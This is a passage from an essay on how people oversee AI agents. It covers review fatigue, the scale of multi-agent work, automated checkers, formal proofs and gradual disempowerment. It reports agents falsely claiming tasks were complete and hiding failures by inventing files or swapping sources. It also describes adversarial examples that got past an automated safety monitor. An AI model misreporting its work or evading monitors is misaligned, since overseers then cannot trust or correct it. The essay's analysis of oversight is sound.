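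Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Measuring how long each person spends on a review is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may learn to delay their click rather than read. Users also seem to dislike features that reduce their reliance on AI.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its user a page to read, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are improving. The first point is convincing. The second is harder to assess, because the total harm depends on how often agents make mistakes as well as how well people adapt, and more capable agents may make fewer mistakes.

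### Eight hundred and eighty thousand hours of work

The image of one person at a keyboard working with one agent is already outdated. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

**10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours**

A person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 489 years to watch all of the agents' work at normal speed. Spending one minute on each agent-hour would still take about eight years. If each person could supervise ten agents at once, the project would have needed 1,000 supervisors on duty around the clock for almost four days.

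People have far less to review if something selects what they see. If one agent-hour in 1,000 needs a six-minute review, the 880 reviews take 88 hours in total, which a few people working in shifts could manage. But the oversight then depends on whatever picks those 880 agent-hours, since nobody will see the other 879,120.

### What differs from earlier automation

An autopilot has a limited set of modes, and engineers can check their combinations. Nobody can list everything an agent might do to "fix the website", so its supervisor has no complete set of procedures to learn. The agent may also change when the developer updates the model. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* points out that a supervisor's understanding of a learning system can go out of date without the supervisor noticing.

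Agents also explain themselves in fluent language, unlike the light that misled operators about a valve at Three Mile Island. Endsley argues that the more natural an AI system's language is, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Explanations can help a supervisor who checks them, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary.

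An agent's account of its own work may be false. Forty-one percent of the developers in Wu's survey often saw agents report that a task was complete when parts were missing or broken. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which agents that ran into obstacles concealed their failure by inventing files or replacing a source they could not open. A false report can be an ordinary error rather than an attempt to deceive. But if training rewards reports that pass inspection, an agent's errors, unlike those of a broken gauge, may collect in the places that people seldom inspect.

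Supervisors therefore need evidence that does not come from the agent, such as a log it cannot edit. Only 20 percent of the developers in the survey recorded or audited their agents' actions.

### Letting machines do the checking

Anthropic's result supports using machines to check machines, since the automatic check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. When the firm Apollo Research tested the check with artificial examples built to get past it, it missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. A second model can also share the first one's mistakes, although one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt safer when two agents gave similar answers.

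Machine checking works best in mathematics. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive the explanation is. If an agent falsely reports a finished proof, the program returns an error. OpenAI's solution has a computer-checked proof, so nobody had to read 880,000 hours of work to know that the solution was correct.

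A mathematician still has to read a theorem's statement and definitions to know what was proved. OpenAI's theorem is that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A proof for a fluid without such a force would establish a different theorem, and the proof assistant would accept either proof.

With software, a gap between the statement that is proved and what people intended can be dangerous. Suppose an agent proves that the program in a drug pump never exceeds the maximum dose. That statement would also be true of a program that never delivers any drug. The hospital then adds a requirement that the patient receive the prescribed dose, and the agent proves that too. The program may still use the wrong patient's prescription, because the statement assumed the prescription was the right one. This is Wiener's old problem of making sure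 that the purpose people give a machine is the one they really want.

Machine checking makes the human task much smaller. A statement may fill one page and its proof thousands, so an expert who has to read only the statement can give it full attention. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people could stop reading the code if they took complete responsibility for the tests. Ordinary tests try only a limited number of cases, so they don't justify this, but a proof of a complete and correct statement nearly does. Writing such a statement takes deep knowledge of the job, and for many jobs, such as designing a pleasant website, nobody knows how to write one.

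A proof also covers only the result, not whether the agents stayed on the computers they were allowed to use while looking for it. Overseers need access limits to keep agents on those computers and logs to check that they stayed there.

### Losing influence gradually

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that a society might keep a person in charge of every important system and still lose influence over its own direction, even if no AI system seizes power. They called this gradual disempowerment.

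Chin and colleagues summarise an argument that the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want because of the incentives within them. These institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Suppose a government gets half of its revenue from taxes on wages, which a general strike would threaten. If AI does most of the work and that share falls to 5 percent, the government loses far less by ignoring the strikers. Competition also encourages companies to remove people from decisions that AI makes faster, because a company that keeps them involved may lose business to one that does not.

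In the terms used for operators, this is a loss of authority, but nobody orders the transfer. The proposed remedies are to measure and strengthen people's influence and to limit that of AI.

Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, whereas some critics say that humanity never controlled its future and so cannot lose control of it. No single voter controls an economy, but voters together can remove a government, and that ability can shrink. Chin and colleagues also argue that people may keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems that help provide it. This argument weakens the assumption that handing a decision to a machine always means losing control.

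A more serious objection is that people's rights do not depend on their usefulness. Pensioners vote, and shareholders receive income from companies where they have never worked. AI could also give ordinary citizens help that only governments and large companies can afford now, such as an expert reading of a budget. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their position shows little about a country that needs almost nobody to work. And citizens who cannot tell whether an AI adviser has read the budget correctly have the same problem as the developer who trusted code in an unfamiliar language.

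The claim describes a trend that researchers could look for. They could track how often people reverse the decisions of AI systems in government and business, but a low figure, like the 97 percent approval rate, could mean either that the decisions were good or that people had stopped checking them. Anthropic could find out which is true of its users by planting a dangerous command, but researchers can't run that test on a country. They would have to compare countries that adopt AI at different speeds and see whether public spending follows voters' wishes less closely in those that depend least on human work.
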